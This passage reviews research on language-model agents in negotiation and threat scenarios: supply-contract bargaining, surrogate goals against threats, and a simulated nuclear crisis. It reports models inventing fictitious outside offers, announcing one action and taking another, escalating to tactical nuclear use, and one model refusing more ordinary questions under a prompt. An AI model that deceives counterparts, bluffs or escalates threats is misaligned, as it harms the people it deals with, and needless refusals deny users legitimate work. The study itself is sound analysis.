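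*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared the behavior of nine models with the predictions of game theory. The models played firms in 2,160 supply-contract negotiations, which varied in the type of buyer, who made the first offer and how patient the parties were. The models received the figures they needed to work out a good strategy, but not the strategy itself, so the study tests whether they can turn a description of their situation into sensible offers. The split of the gains is weaker evidence about the models, because buyers and sellers had different prompts and the shares may partly reflect the wording.

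Some models adjust poorly to their situation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that the models it tested tended to favour either the buyer or the seller whatever the scenario. GPT-4.1-mini rarely changed its strategy, while o4-mini was extremely sensitive to context. Some models also invented outside offers to strengthen their position, and o4-mini did this most.

Such a lie can be worth a lot if the other side believes it. In the first example, A and B divide 100 units with fallbacks of 20 and 10, and Nash's rule gives A 55. If A convinces B that its fallback is 40, it gets 65. Like a threat, lying about a fallback changes what the other side thinks failure would bring, but it takes less to do. Van Damme and Lang's result suggests that the lie shouldn't work for long against a party that understands the incentive to exaggerate, unless talks sometimes break down.

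In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) presented models with explicit threats. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his business unless he buys a listing in its directory.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. None of the theories of bargaining predicts this, since a target that wouldn't be hurt has no reason to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models do this because pointless threats are rare in the text they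 learn from. If someone in a story threatens to bake very salty bread, the writer has probably given the target a reason to mind.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that the models would respond to real threats in more varied ways and ignore pointless ones. The rates at which models conceded in the main experiment are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave without such instructions. The models were also old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Still, the early trials suggest that skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee sensible responses to threats.

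### Simulated nuclear crises

The largest body of evidence on models threatening each other comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

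The table shows how many conditional threats each model made, how often opponents rated its resolve as highly credible, and how often its actions roughly matched its announcements. The last two columns cover everything a model did, not only its threats.

| Model | Conditional threats | Resolve rated highly credible | Actions that matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 46% | 72% |
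| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 51% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 26% | 50% |

Opponents stepped down on the next turn after 77 of the 285 threats (27 per cent) and held firm or escalated after the rest. The rate was nearly the same for threats from Claude (29 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (27 per cent), although GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with matching action. Judging whether the threats had any effect would require comparing these rates with how often opponents stepped down without being threatened.

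Nuclear strikes rarely made opponents back down either. Payne reports a rate of 18 per cent in one analysis and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

The models' announcements misled opponents in different ways. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline. Twice, Gemini judged that GPT-5.2 was bluffing just before an all-out nuclear attack by GPT-5.2. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents turned into full-scale war.

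Bargaining theory may explain the deadline result. A side that is behind on the last turn will lose anyway, so its fallback is already terrible and escalation puts little more at risk. In one such game, GPT-5.2's reasoning compared the danger of using nuclear weapons with certain defeat. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different stories from those without, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

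In Payne's study, no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the original positions, which they chose 6.9 per cent of the time. Payne calls this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, the two sides had nothing to gain from a deal except avoiding mutual destruction, and a concession gave up territory for nothing in return. In Fearon's model, by contrast, both sides avoid the costs of war by settling. The war game is therefore better evidence of how models behave in a contest than of how they would bargain if a good deal were available.

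The stories also encouraged aggression. In one, Payne told the models that whoever hesitated would face total annihilation. In another, allies would desert a leader who backed down. Payne replies that if such cues had determined the outcome, the three models would have behaved alike, which they didn't. This is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show that any of them would escalate as much with a neutral story. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario, and very sensitive to how it was framed.

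The games in which a model played itself are a small test of the idea that similar agents will avoid threatening each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Each pair played only one game, the two games had different stories, and the argument applies only if a model knows it is facing a copy of itself. At most, the games show that using the same model on both sides doesn't ensure restraint.

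### Giving a model a surrogate goal

The main experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues was the first to test surrogate goals in language models. For each real threat in their 101 scenarios, they wrote a substitute in which the threatener would instead burn the money it would have spent on carrying out the threat. The fraudulent company, for example, would burn the cash it might have spent on spreading rumours. They wanted the model to give in to the substitute exactly as often as to the real threat.

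The simplest method was to explain the idea in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5. The most elaborate method used three separate requests to a model:

1. Decide whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. Respond to the rewritten message, without seeing the original.

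The last request keeps the model from knowing that the threat is harmless, since a model that knew this might be less willing to give in.

A surrogate goal should also leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, so the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The last column of the table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's choices in those scenarios.

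| Method | Match between responses to real and substitute threats | Change when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering at once | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three requests | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The three-request method had the fewest side effects overall, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, which left only 55 usable scenarios. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus also scored much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4, which is similarly capable, did not show this drop.

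These results show only that a model can respond to a surrogate threat much as it would to a real one. No threatener in the experiment had to choose which threat to make or decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. A threatener may find the three-request method easier to trust, because the program linking the requests is ordinary code and could be easier to inspect than a trained model's goals. The threatener would still need proof that nothing could override the program.

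The responses were also unusually simple, since the model could only give in or refuse. If the restaurant owner could answer the rumours with advertisements, it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this problem and suggest instead measuring how much an opponent extracts with each kind of threat.

Current AI models can follow a surrogate goal more easily than they can see why one might be useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's informal impression, from using them as research assistants, is that they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

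### Assigned roles, low stakes and missing commitments

The people in Aberdeen earned more money if they got a better deal, and took home between £13 and £19 on average. A language model that wins territory in a war game gains nothing it can use. It may be continuing the story as such stories usually go, and its refusal to concede may reflect how people write about leaders in a crisis. A system with its own goals would have something to lose in a real conflict, which might make it more careful or more ruthless.

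Assigned roles make the results even harder to interpret. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. While playing that leader, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. It could have been acting strategically or following its brief. Each model kept its style when Payne had it play both sides, which suggests that the role wasn't the whole explanation.

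Nash's model requires a way for a party to bind itself, which the war game lacked. The models could announce one action and take another, so their threats were closer to bluffs than to commitments. Both Nash and his critics would expect such threats to have a low success rate. That low rate doesn't show how a model would respond to a rival that had proved it would carry out its threat, or whether a model would make such a commitment before checking what its rival had done.

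Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments. Some tendencies may persist across model generations, since Payne found parallels with an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative. But GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared when the games had deadlines, so even a stable tendency may not predict what a model will do in a new situation.

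A closer test would have two agents divide a limited supply of computing time that both needed for tasks they were trained to complete. Experimenters could vary each agent's fallback and let some agents make verified commitments to waste the other's computing time. They could also require agents to give something up for that ability. Comparing the same agents with and without it would show whether threats changed the division and how much computing time the agents lost when talks failed.
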